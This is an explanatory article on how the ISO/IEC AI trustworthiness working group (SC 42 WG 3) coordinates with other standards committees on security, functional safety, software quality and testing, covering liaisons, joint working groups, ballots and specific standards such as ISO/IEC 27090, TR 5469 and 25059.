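# How the ISO/IEC working group on AI trustworthiness coordinates with other standards bodies

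## WG 3 and the forms of cooperation between standards committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards for use worldwide. Their members are national standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany, BSI in the United Kingdom and ANSI in the United States. ISO covers nearly every field, while IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Both cover computing, so they run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) has covered artificial intelligence since 2018, and its Working Group 3 (WG 3) drafts the documents on trustworthiness.

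ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". Its notes list reliability, security, privacy, safety, transparency and several other characteristics. Other committees already covered most of these when SC 42 began. SC 27 writes security and privacy standards, SC 7 covers software quality and testing, and IEC's technical committee TC 65 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Nearly every WG 3 project therefore overlaps with another committee's work.

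According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the subcommittee leads JTC 1's programme on AI and guides other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. This scope adds to the exchanges between committees. SC 42 set up WG 3 in October 2018, at a meeting in Sunnyvale, California, and assigned it three reports, on bias, the robustness of neural networks, and trustworthiness in general. Six years later, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) listed ten publications, on subjects that included risk management, controllability and functional safety. Nine more projects were under way, including ones on transparency, explainability and human oversight. The group had held 41 teleconferences in the six months since its previous plenary week.

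### Who drafts and who votes

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, contain the rules for this work. ISO/IEC (2026) reissued them as one text for both organisations, replacing the older edition and its separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements. The new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) had announced.

National bodies appoint a working group's experts, who then act in a personal capacity, work by consensus and send recommendations to the parent committee. Voting takes place in the parent committee, SC 42, rather than in the working group, and each country has one vote. Participating members (P-members) must vote on the committee's ballots; observing members (O-members) receive documents and may comment. SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025).

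An International Standard normally passes through these stages:

- **Proposal.** P-members vote, usually over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts.
- **Working draft.** The working group writes the text until its experts agree on it.
- **Committee draft.** Members of SC 42 comment for at least eight weeks. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues. Unanimity is unnecessary and nobody has a veto.
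- **Enquiry draft.** All ISO and IEC national bodies may vote over twelve weeks, whether or not they belong to SC 42.
- **Final draft.** The same national bodies vote again over six weeks. Nobody can make technical changes at this point.

The last two ballots both require two-thirds of the P-members' votes to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. Abstentions are not counted, and there can be many of them. When SC 42's members voted on whether to launch a proposal on the risks of generative AI, Filip recorded 23 in favour, 6 against and 11 abstentions, and reported 79.3% support, although the 23 were a little over half of the 40 countries that answered.

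Committees use a Technical Specification for subjects that are still developing. It may contain requirements, but its approval process is shorter than that of an International Standard, with only one eight-week ballot among the committee's own P-members. A country that participates in SC 27 but not in SC 42 therefore has no vote on an SC 42 Technical Specification, though it can vote on an SC 42 International Standard at the end of the process. A Technical Report is purely informative, and SC 42 can start one by resolution, without a proposal ballot.

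### Liaison, enhanced liaison and joint working group

A liaison is the least involved form of formal cooperation between two committees. They exchange documents, including proposals and working drafts, and one names a representative to follow the other's work. Under ISO/IEC rules, the representative may speak in meetings, send written comments and sit in working groups, but only to give the home committee's view on matters within its competence. The representative may not vote. A committee must accept a liaison request from another ISO or IEC committee.

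A liaison may also give only one committee access to the other's documents. In December 2020, ISO's page for SC 42 listed 30 committees that could read SC 42's documents and 27 whose documents SC 42 could read. SC 42 had access to the robotics committee's documents, for example, but the robotics committee was not listed as having access to SC 42's.

Outside organisations join in one of three categories. A category A organisation takes part at committee level, where it receives the documents, attends meetings and appoints experts to working groups. It may also propose new projects, which its experts may lead. The OECD used category A status to bring a project into SC 42's programme. Category B is for intergovernmental bodies that only want to stay informed. A category C organisation joins one working group, where it can draft and comment but cannot lead. Admission requires the approval of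 two-thirds of the P-members voting. In WG 3, an expert from a category A organisation speaks in a personal capacity, while a representative from a sister committee must keep to that committee's position.

Enhanced liaison is a JTC 1 arrangement that a committee declares by resolution. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standing Document on Liaisons* (2021) defines it as a liaison whose representatives "have additional responsibilities". They present their committee's work at the partner's plenaries, propose plans for joint topics and look for openings to contribute. The arrangement does not transfer votes or control of a text. In practice, the term has come to mean that one committee keeps the project while the other organises its experts to help with the drafting, and SC 42's liaison with SC 27 is the main example. The arrangement's status is now unclear, because the standing document accompanied the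 JTC 1 supplement that the 2026 Directives replaced, and the liaison clauses of those Directives do not contain the term.

A joint working group is the only form of cooperation that changes who writes the drafts. Two or more committees appoint experts to one group, which may have a convenor from each committee, and all the committees must reach consensus on the final committee draft. One committee administers the project. It prepares the drafts for ballot, ensures that comments are answered and maintains the publication afterwards. If the same organisation administers all the committees, only the administering committee holds a ballot, and each country is asked to consult its experts in each committee's field before it votes. If the committees come from both ISO and IEC, each organisation holds its own ballot. If one ballot fails and the committees cannot agree on what to do next, each decides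 for itself how to proceed.

| Form | Who controls the text | What the partner may do | Who votes | Nearest ISO–IEC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison between committees | The committee with the project | Read, speak and comment within its own field | National bodies, through the committee with the project | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Category A | The committee with the project | Comment, appoint experts, lead and propose projects | National bodies only | None |
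| Category C | The committee with the project | Draft and comment in one working group | National bodies only | None |
| Enhanced liaison | The committee with the project | As in a liaison, with joint planning added | National bodies, through the committee with the project | 4 |
| Joint working group | The partners together; one administers | Write the text and agree to the committee draft | National bodies, in one ballot or in one per organisation | 5 |

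Control here means control of the project. The copyright in every draft belongs to ISO, IEC or both.

The last column refers to five numbered modes of cooperation between an ISO committee and an IEC committee, described in earlier editions of the Directives. In Mode 1, one organisation does the work and keeps the other informed. In Mode 2, the other organisation also sends written contributions. In Mode 3, the lead organisation subcontracts a defined part of the drafting but runs the ballots itself. In Mode 4, delegates from the other organisation attend meetings and can speak but not vote. In Mode 5, the two organisations work jointly on equal terms. The 2026 edition still uses "Mode 5" for joint working groups. No form of liaison corresponds to Mode 3.

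The numbered modes of cooperation do not formally apply between two subcommittees of JTC 1, but experts use the numbers anyway. In October 2024, WG 3 was considering a document on the governance aspects of human oversight, a subject close to the work of SC 40, the subcommittee for IT governance. Filip described the choice as "enhanced liaison or mode 5", meaning that SC 40 would either help with the document or co-write it. By the end of the week, the group had decided that the proposal needed more work and had not chosen between the two options.

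### A small case: watermarks and graphical symbols

The same Versailles meeting shows how a liaison comes about. WG 3's roadmapping group had been preparing a proposal for a watermarking project and had planned to ask SC 42 for a ballot. At the end of the week, the group decided the proposal was not ready. It recommended a liaison with ISO/TC 145, the ISO committee on graphical symbols, and proposed Tom Lebrun of Canada as the representative.

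On 11 October, SC 42 approved the liaison and appointed Lebrun as representative "from SC 42 to ISO/TC 145" (Resolution 371 in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). WG 3 had the idea and found Lebrun, but the liaison belongs to SC 42. Neither document gives a reason for it. A plausible reason is that a standard on marking AI output might come to include a visible sign, and the Directives require committees to submit any graphical symbol to the committee that registers them. Lebrun could learn early what ISO/TC 145 would accept. The liaison did not give SC 42 a vote in ISO/TC 145 or give ISO/TC 145 control over the watermarking proposal.

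That week SC 42 also granted WG 3's requests for two ballots on new projects and longer timetables for two existing ones. At least one country objected or abstained on each of these four resolutions, and Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed the ballot on assessing reliability. SC 42's members therefore have the power to decide, although they followed the working group on these requests.

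### How much of this there is

SC 42 had over 85 liaisons in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, with 23 organisations in category A and three in category C. In 2020 it had liaisons with eight outside organisations, all in category A. The total measures access more than activity, since a liaison whose representative rarely speaks counts as much as one whose representative reshapes a draft.

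Joint working groups are a better sign of serious cooperation, because both sides give up time and some control. In 2025 SC 42 had six active joint working groups and five working groups of its own. The joint groups cover testing (with SC 7), health informatics, functional safety (with IEC's SC 65A), natural language processing, conformity assessment and finance. None of them is part of WG 3, though WG 3 had worked on testing and functional safety first. SC 42 shares the drafting with its partners but administers all six groups. It also administered a seventh, on the governance of AI, which disbanded in 2022 when its standard was complete. In 2018 SC 42 had agreed to support that project only if it had the administrative lead.

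The number of links is still growing. At its May 2026 plenary, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) assigned resource-efficient software to SC 39, its subcommittee on sustainability and data centres, which plans a Technical Report with experts from SC 7 and SC 42. At the same meeting, JTC 1 also set up a group to make the case for a process that would identify committees with a "horizontal function", meaning that their work applies to many fields. SC 42 would be an obvious candidate because it describes its own standards as horizontal.

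### Finding gaps and overlaps

WG 3 has to know where its subjects overlap with those of other committees before it can choose a form of cooperation. It uses a large table, the *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3), to find these overlaps. A version from about 2022 has rows for some forty characteristics, from accountability to vulnerability, and columns for twenty documents, nearly all of them SC 42's own. Letters in the cells show how each document treats each characteristic: "D" means it defines the term, "d" that it imports a definition, "g" that it gives guidance, and "c" that it considers controls.

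An empty row points to a possible gap. In that version, five rows were empty: calibration, certification, human dignity, maintenance and traceability. A row with many entries points to a possible overlap, as with bias. SC 42's terminology standard defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups, while a report on testing AI-based systems defines it as the distance between a model's predicted value and a desired fair prediction. Because the first definition concerns how people or things are treated and the second concerns a model's output, a developer could pass a test for one while failing a test for the other.

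WG 3 also coordinates with other committees by borrowing their definitions, which requires no liaison. As the definitions under the table show, its documents took "functional safety" from IEC 61508, the basic standard in that field; "integrity" from SC 27's security vocabulary; and "security" from SC 7's quality model. Borrowing a definition keeps two committees' texts compatible as long as both keep the same wording.

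The matrix is a limited guide to other committees' work. An empty row means only that SC 42's documents do not cover a term, which another committee may have covered for years. The matrix also does not show whether a document's advice on a term is consistent with advice elsewhere, and several cells carry question marks. WG 3 has therefore also compared its coverage with outside lists. In 2024 Filip reported a gap analysis based on the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and named safety in general and the robustness of systems other than neural networks as remaining gaps. For security and privacy, the plan was to follow SC 27's projects.

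### The other trustworthiness group

JTC 1 has a second working group titled "Trustworthiness", WG 13, which deals with information technology in general. JTC 1 created it in November 2019, a year after WG 3, and it reports directly to JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1/WG 13's *Trustworthiness* (2026) lists its tasks as developing a common conceptual model, general frameworks and vocabularies, and an inventory of trustworthiness work across many standards bodies, with a "heat map" much like WG 3's matrix on a wider scale. WG 13's scope excludes "domain specific" documents like those JTC 1's subcommittees write, which leaves AI to SC 42. The two sides exchange liaison representatives. The definition of trustworthiness that WG 13's predecessor proposed in 2019 is practically the same as the one in WG 3's first overview.

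In principle, WG 13 supplies the general concepts and WG 3 applies them to AI. But WG 3 wrote most of its early documents before there was a general model to apply. Its overview of trustworthiness in AI came out in 2020 and WG 13's general vocabulary in 2022, while WG 13's own overview, ISO/IEC 31303, had only reached the enquiry ballot by the autumn of 2026. If the final ISO/IEC 31303 uses different concepts, WG 3 will have to adopt them when it revises those documents, or explain why AI needs its own.

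## Security, privacy and functional safety: SC 27 and IEC TC 65

SC 27 had been writing security and privacy standards for decades when SC 42 began. IEC's SC 65A, the subcommittee of TC 65 that maintains IEC 61508, was similarly established in functional safety. SC 27 writes the standards on security and privacy in AI, and SC 42 contributes through enhanced liaison. SC 42 and SC 65A jointly write the standards on functional safety in AI.

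The order of events probably explains much of the difference. SC 27 was already studying AI and privacy by April 2019, so SC 42 joined work in progress. On functional safety, SC 42 started its own report in 2020 and brought in SC 65A while developing it.

### How WG 3 came to follow SC 27

At its April 2019 plenary in Dublin, SC 42 asked WG 3 to review SC 27's study "AI impact on privacy" and send comments through SC 42's liaison representative by 15 June, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024). In October, SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to work with SC 27. Ad hoc groups have a limited task and lapse unless the committee renews them, and SC 42 renewed this one at five plenaries in a row, from spring 2021 to April 2023. Its purpose was first to "collaborate with" SC 27, then to "respond to" it, and finally to support the enhanced liaison.

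WG 3 had no security or privacy project of its own by October 2024, when Filip reported that it was following SC 27's projects. Some people worked in both SC 27 and SC 42. Milan Patel of the United Kingdom, who edited SC 27's standard on AI security, had also edited SC 42's framework for machine learning systems. In October 2024, SC 27 appointed Rusne Juozapaitiene of Lithuania as its representative to SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024*, 2024).

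At the same meeting, SC 27 agreed to form a joint working group with SC 37, the biometrics subcommittee, on condition that SC 27 had the administrative lead. It also objected to a JTC 1 plan for a new subcommittee on consumer privacy, arguing that this would disrupt current projects and that expertise could not easily be moved to a new committee. The United States and New Zealand voted against that objection, and Ireland abstained. SC 42 administers all its own joint groups, so a joint group on AI security would have required one of the two committees to give up the lead. Neither committee has given this as the reason for choosing enhanced liaison, but it is consistent with how both have acted elsewhere.

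### What ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 cover

SC 27's WG 4, which deals with security controls and services, wrote ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems that ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) is the British edition. The standard covers threats specific to AI over a system's whole life cycle, with about a page on each threat explaining how the attack works, how it could harm the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it.

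IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page by a company that tracks SC 27's standards, counts at least a dozen threats. They include:

- **Poisoning:** an attacker corrupts the training data or the model.
- **Evasion:** an attacker crafts an input that makes a trained system give a wrong answer.
- **Membership inference and model inversion:** an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, or reconstructs some of that data.
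- **Model stealing:** an attacker copies the model or the data behind it.
- **Prompt injection:** an attacker slips instructions into the text that a system processes.

One clause covers how mitigations affect the threats and each other, and an annex maps attacks to life cycle stages and the assets at risk. The drafters drew on four standards from SC 42's programme for terminology, life cycle, management and governance. Their use of these standards is probably the most visible effect of the liaison on the text.

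ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy, comes from SC 27's WG 5. It sets out a procedure for identifying, evaluating and treating privacy risks, applies it to AI models, and then shows where in the life cycle developers can build in protection. Like ISO/IEC 27090, it covers membership inference, model inversion and poisoning. If a hospital's diagnostic model revealed that a certain patient was in the training data, the hospital would have a security incident under 27090 and a privacy risk to that patient under 27091.

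The privacy standard is behind the security one. In October 2024 SC 27 extended the standard's publication deadline by nine months, to 3 November 2026, citing "unforeseen circumstances, now resolved". National bodies had until late February 2026 to respond to the enquiry draft. ISO's entry shows that ISO/IEC approved the text for the final stage and registered it as a final draft on 13 July 2026.

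### Too narrow and too slow?

IsecT's main complaint about 27090 is that it deals almost entirely with deliberate attacks and largely leaves out design flaws, bugs, power failures and insiders. The document also protects the owners of AI systems rather than the people criminals might use AI systems to target.

SC 27 seems to have narrowed the standard on purpose. The committee draft that ISO/IEC circulated in early 2024 covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the published scope covers threats and compromises "specific to" them. Accidental failures are covered by SC 42's robustness standards and its work with SC 65A, and ordinary computer security by SC 27's older standards. That answers the point about bugs and power failures, but not the one about criminals using AI for fraud or phishing, which none of these documents is meant to cover.

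IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* (2025) similarly criticises the privacy draft, calling its scope "rather academic and constrained". The draft largely leaves out the decision whether to build a system, and IsecT found too little on what a company should do when people withdraw consent after it has trained a model on their data. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society, covers part of the decision whether to build. Withdrawn consent is harder to hand to another committee because it is a privacy question. However, IsecT was reviewing the enquiry draft, and it also found useful material there on consent management, encryption, anonymisation and auditing.

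SC 27 began work on 27090 in 2022 and in October 2024 still expected to publish it in May 2025. It came out seventeen months after that. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* (2026) cites the project as an example of ISO's slow processes and notes that ChatGPT appeared in the year the work began. It attributes the slowness to the effort of getting everyone to agree on a worthwhile text.

The project took roughly four years, but the three votes on an International Standard take only about half a year in all at their minimum lengths. Drafting, comments and editing took the rest. The published text covers prompt injection, which became a widespread worry only once chatbots were in general use, so the drafters did update their list of threats after 2022. IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) called the standard timely, but a company that deployed a chatbot in 2023 had to look elsewhere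 for advice.

### From WG 3's report to a joint group

An example of functional safety is a control system that stops a factory press when a light curtain detects a hand near it. In IEC 61508, the press is the "equipment under control" and stopping it is the safety function. The standard addresses whether that function will work when needed. Egawa and Mariani (2022) started from the same definitions in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, where they presented ISO/IEC TR 5469, the WG 3 report they edited.

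SC 42 opened liaisons with TC 65 and then SC 65A during 2019, and approved the report as a WG 3 project in April 2020. A year later it decided to ask SC 65A for comments. The arrangement then looked much like the one with SC 27, except that SC 42 was responsible for the text. The arrangement changed in April 2023, when SC 42 approved a joint working group that it would lead and agreed to ballot a follow-up document containing requirements. SC 65A confirmed the group, JWG 4, that July.

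WG 3 still finished the report. The September 2023 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), carries WG 3's name, and ISO/IEC (2024) published the final text on 8 January 2024. Mariani later convened JWG 4. SC 65A shares the drafting in that group, but the group's leadership comes from SC 42. The officer list in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's 2025 business plan has no co-convenor from SC 65A, although it names partner co-convenors for four other joint groups.

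### What TR 5469 contains

The report covers three cases:

- **AI inside a safety function.** A vision model notices a person near a robot and stops it.
- **Conventional safeguards around AI.** A model steers the robot, and an ordinary light curtain stops it.
- **AI as a design tool.** Engineers use AI to develop a safety function.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), developers then classify their system in two ways. One is by usage level, which depends on the AI's role.

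| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to stop a robot |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no such decisions | A model that diagnoses sensor faults |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates the stopping logic |
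| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | A tool that checks the design of an alarm |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors trigger the emergency stop more often |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A model isolated from the safety system |

The technology class depends on how well existing methods fit. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods of testing, design and supervision can cover the rest. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

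A developer can use the two classifications together to work out what is possible. At Level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. At every other level, there is no accepted route for Class III. The AI at these levels may learn only during development, because a model that kept learning in use would drift from the version engineers had tested.

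TR 5469 takes most of its vocabulary from IEC 61508 and uses that standard as its benchmark. One annex examines how far each requirement in the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI, and another maps the IEC 61508 life cycle to SC 42's. IEC 61508 assumes that engineers write down what the software should do and then check each safeguard against that specification, but in machine learning the training data takes the place of the specification. If engineers add images of people in dark clothing to fix one weakness, they cannot test the effect of those images separately, and the new images may undo an earlier fix. When TR 5469 was published, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

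The two fields also use the same words differently. For safety engineers, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that can be positive. TR 5469 includes both definitions, then uses the safety one. "Validation" needed similar care because in machine learning it can mean a check during training, while in functional safety it is a check on the safety of the finished system.

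### TS 22440 and its joint ballot

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can inform but cannot set requirements. For Class II technology, its table calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" but does not specify one. JWG 4 is writing those requirements as ISO/IEC TS 22440, which began as a single document and now has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Under the scope that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 set for part 1, developers should use it together with existing functional safety standards, so it adds to IEC 61508 without replacing it. Germany's national committee on functional safety is responsible for the German version.

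Under SC 42's 2025 business plan, SC 42, SC 65A and JTC 21 (the European AI standards committee) would vote jointly on both the committee draft and the draft Technical Specification within about a year of September 2025. According to ISO/IEC, the vote on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, which leaves the vote on the draft Technical Specification before publication. The plan then allows for a second edition, possibly as a full International Standard.

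In a joint ballot, SC 65A votes on the text as a committee, which SC 42 could not do on 27090. The joint route is also more demanding, because JWG 4 has to satisfy three committees with one text.

### A sticker on a road sign

TR 5469 refers to research in which stickers on objects misled image models. For example, stickers on a stop sign could cause the camera software in an automated vehicle to read it as a speed limit sign.

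**The security threat** is the person with the stickers. Under 27090 this is an evasion attack, and the developer has to consider who could carry it out, how to detect it and how to make it harder. TR 5469 distinguishes attacks like this one, in which the software runs as designed but produces the wrong answer, from attacks that break the software itself, such as a buffer overflow. It leaves the second kind to existing security standards. The report also advises developers to compare possible attackers with possible victims. Protection may be unnecessary if attackers can harm only themselves, but on a public road they can harm others.

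**The robustness failure** is the change in the model's answer, whatever caused it. Mud, snow or faded paint could have the same effect with no attacker at all. WG 3 kept this subject for itself in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove that a model's answer stays the same within set limits. For an image *x*, a model *f* and a limit *ε*, a typical property is:

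*f(x′) = f(x)* for every image *x′* with *‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε*

If the proof succeeds, no image within the limit can change the answer. But *ε* often stands for a slight change to every pixel. A sticker changes a few pixels drastically, so a developer would need a separate proof for changes confined to a patch.

Part 3, on statistical methods, would suit road tests better. Work on it was slow in October 2024, when Filip reported that WG 3 had cancelled two project meetings for lack of contributions. The target publication date was then August 2026. Another preliminary project was examining whether the methods would work for other kinds of AI, and WG 3 decided that project needed more work before a ballot.

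The safety hazard is what the vehicle does after misreading a stop sign. The error may do no harm if the vehicle also checks a map, or if an independent braking system reacts to crossing traffic. The sign reader belongs at Level A1 if it makes decisions within a safety function, but Level C fits better if it only influences how often the independent brakes have to act. TR 5469 covers keeping the vehicle safe during an attack but not stopping the attacker. A carmaker would turn first to the road vehicle standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO wrote to help developers argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk.

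One set of tests could serve all three purposes. Engineers would film clean, dirty and stickered signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and record every reading. Red teamers, who test a system by acting as attackers, could supply the stickers. For some defences, TR 5469 recommends a demanding test that uses attacks optimised to survive changes in the image.

| Question | Documents | What the shared test supplies | What the developer must add |
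|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker cause the error, and do the defences work? | ISO/IEC 27090 | How often each sticker succeeds, with and without a defence | The attackers' likely knowledge, access and motives |
| How much does accuracy fall when the sign changes? | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Accuracy under each condition | The range of conditions the vehicle must handle |
| Could the error hurt someone? | TR 5469, TS 22440 | Which wrong readings occur, and for how long | The vehicle's response, its other safeguards and the severity of a crash |

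The results mean different things for security, accuracy and safety, though. If 30 of 100 stickers fool the camera, the attack is clearly practical, and accuracy on that set of signs is 70%. The vehicle's chance of failing at a junction depends on how often people put stickers on signs, and attacks do not happen at a steady rate as failures of worn components do. A safety engineer who used 30% as the probability of failure would therefore get a meaningless risk estimate.

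A defence against one risk can also create another. A vehicle that stops whenever a sign looks suspicious is less likely to drive through a junction when it should stop, but anyone could block the road by putting a sticker on a sign. TR 5469 recognises that security and safety properties can conflict and leaves the choice to the design of the whole system. According to BSI, TS 22440 will include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. BSI describes JWG 4 as a group of experts from SC 42 and SC 65A. SC 27 is not a partner, so its security experts will have to comment through SC 42 or their national bodies.

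## Software quality, testing and ethics in design: SC 7 and IEEE

SC 7 is JTC 1's subcommittee on software and systems engineering. WG 3 writes the standards on the quality of AI systems with advice from an SC 7 liaison representative, and a joint working group of SC 7 and SC 42 writes the standards on testing. IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, has long published software standards jointly with SC 7. Its own standards on ethics, transparency and bias cover several of WG 3's subjects.

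### Why AI strains the older frameworks

SC 7's quality standards form the ISO/IEC 25000 series, or SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). The central document, ISO/IEC 25010, divides product quality into characteristics such as reliability and security, and divides those into sub-characteristics. One sub-characteristic, functional correctness, means that the product gives accurate results. A buyer can write a requirement for each sub-characteristic, and an evaluator can check whether the product meets it.

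The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series covers software testing. Part 1 introduces the concepts, part 2 describes test processes, part 3 covers documentation and part 4 contains techniques for designing tests. In an ordinary test, the tester chooses an input, works out the expected output and checks whether the software produces it.

A tester can calculate the correct salary to check a payroll program. But a model that summarises contracts can produce many acceptable summaries, and the right answer for a model that predicts loan defaults may not be known for years. Testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being the source they use to determine the correct result. ISO adds that AI systems may give different outputs for the same input and that their behaviour can change over time. A retrained model may fail a test that the previous version passed, even though nobody has changed the code.

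Metamorphic testing gets around part of the problem by comparing two outputs. Suppose a lender's model *s* scores an applicant *x*, and *x′* is the same applicant with a higher income. The tester may not know either correct score but can still require:

*s(x′) ≥ s(x)*

A lower score for *x′* reveals a fault. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is correct, since a model that gave everyone the same score would also pass.

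### ISO/IEC 25059 and the quality of AI

SC 42 approved the plan for ISO/IEC 25059 in October 2020 and assigned it to WG 3. The standard belongs to SC 7's SQuaRE family by title and number, but SC 42 controls the text. The standard keeps the structure of ISO/IEC 25010 and changes what does not fit AI. It redefines functional correctness because, in its words, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A buyer therefore has to specify how often a system may be wrong and under what conditions.

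The first edition added five sub-characteristics to the model of product quality:

| Addition | Belongs to | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | Whether the system learns accurately from data or earlier results |
| User controllability | Usability | Whether a user can intervene in time |
| Transparency | Usability | Whether stakeholders get appropriate information about the system |
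| Robustness | Reliability | Whether the system stays correct when conditions change |
| Intervenability | Security | Whether an operator can step in to prevent harm |

The two kinds of intervention can involve different people. In a driverless taxi, user controllability would cover a passenger's request to stop, and intervenability would cover a remote operator's ability to halt the car before a collision. *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page by the software architecture project arc42, uses the second edition's title and counts six additions.

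A separate model covers quality in use, meaning the results people get from a product in a particular setting. WG 3 extended this model to include the mitigation of societal and ethical risks, which an evaluator cannot judge from the software alone.

ISO/IEC TS 25058, which WG 3 completed in 2024, gives guidance on evaluating a system against these models. SC 42 has begun work on its replacement, which according to ISO will contain a set of quality measures as well as guidance. Without shared measures, two laboratories can both report on "robustness" after testing different things. The new version was still at an early stage in June 2026. Its number no longer includes "TS", so SC 42 apparently intends to make it a full International Standard.

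### Why 25059 needed a second edition so soon

ISO/IEC (2023) published 25059 on 28 June 2023 and marked it for revision on 31 October. The second edition became an approved project in March 2024. Filip said its purpose was to update the references to SC 7's standards and to add a third quality model, for AI services.

The references were out of date because WG 3 had built on the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which SC 7 replaced in November 2023. SC 7 also moved quality in use to a separate standard. Waiting for the new editions would have avoided some of this work but left developers without a quality model for AI in the meantime.

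The services model reflects how many companies now obtain AI. A company that sends its documents to a supplier's model over the internet never has the product to inspect, so it may care more about whether the service is available and whether the supplier gives notice before changing the model. In October 2024 SC 42 changed "Quality model" in the title to "Quality models".

At the same meeting, SC 42 extended the timetable from 24 to 36 months, over the United Kingdom's objection, and set a publication target of 1 September 2026. Filip had described the working draft as good but the situation as "complex". The European enquiry vote closed on 12 March 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, which forecasts publication of the European edition in July 2027. ISO's entry showed in June 2026 that international voting on the enquiry draft had also closed.

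Keeping the project in WG 3 gave SC 42 control of the text but left it dependent on SC 7's revisions. SC 7 decides when to make those revisions, so its liaison representative is important because they can warn WG 3 that a change is coming. Filip thanked the representative, Domenico Natale, for "invaluable input" to both 25059 and 25058.

### How testing moved to a joint group

WG 3 was working on testing before the joint group existed. In October 2019 SC 42 asked WG 3 to study how verification and validation differ between AI and traditional systems. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Meanwhile SC 7 wrote its own Technical Report on testing AI-based systems, which came out in late 2020 as part 11 of the 29119 series.

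When WG 3 proposed a testing project in spring 2021, SC 42 took the proposal to SC 7, which led to Joint Working Group 2 (JWG 2). Its convenors are Adam Leon Smith for SC 42 and Stuart Reid for SC 7, both from the United Kingdom. Smith also edited WG 3's bias documents and the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, so he knew both the quality and testing work in detail.

SC 7 has less formal power here than SC 65A has over functional safety, because only SC 42's members vote on JWG 2's documents.

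The group's first project was numbered as part 11 of SC 7's 29119 series. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11* describes a plan to apply the series' techniques and processes to the AI life cycle. A second project, on verification and validation, was numbered 17847. In October 2024, with Germany abstaining, SC 42 accepted JWG 2's recommendation to combine the two projects in a new series, ISO/IEC 42119.

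| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | In preparation, August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality assessment of text-to-text generative AI | In preparation |

ISO/IEC (2025) describes part 2 as the joint work of SC 7 and SC 42. It applies the 29119 series to AI and makes parts 2 and 3 of that series compulsory, so a company must use SC 7's test processes and documentation to conform to the new document. Testers first identify a system's risks, then choose tests to match. The document adds tests of data quality and of the AI model, as well as measures of how thoroughly a test has covered the model.

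A model that detects skin cancer in photographs may miss cancers on dark skin if most of its training images show light skin. A data test would count the images for each skin tone, and a model test would compare error rates across skin tones. The model test could reveal a serious problem even if the average accuracy looked excellent.

Part 3, which covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, has been slower. It began as a proposal in 2022. In October 2025 ISO and IEC referred the first final draft back to the committee (ISO/IEC, 2025). A second draft followed on 6 February 2026. SC 42 had extended the publication date to July, but Part 3 was still a draft in August (ISO/IEC, 2026).

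### Red teaming and the return to quality

Part 7 gives general guidance on red teaming for any AI technology. According to ISO/IEC, it will cover terminology, the choice of risks and objectives, and how to plan and carry out an assessment in line with the 29119 processes. A common process would make reports easier to compare, though two teams with different skills could follow it and find different weaknesses.

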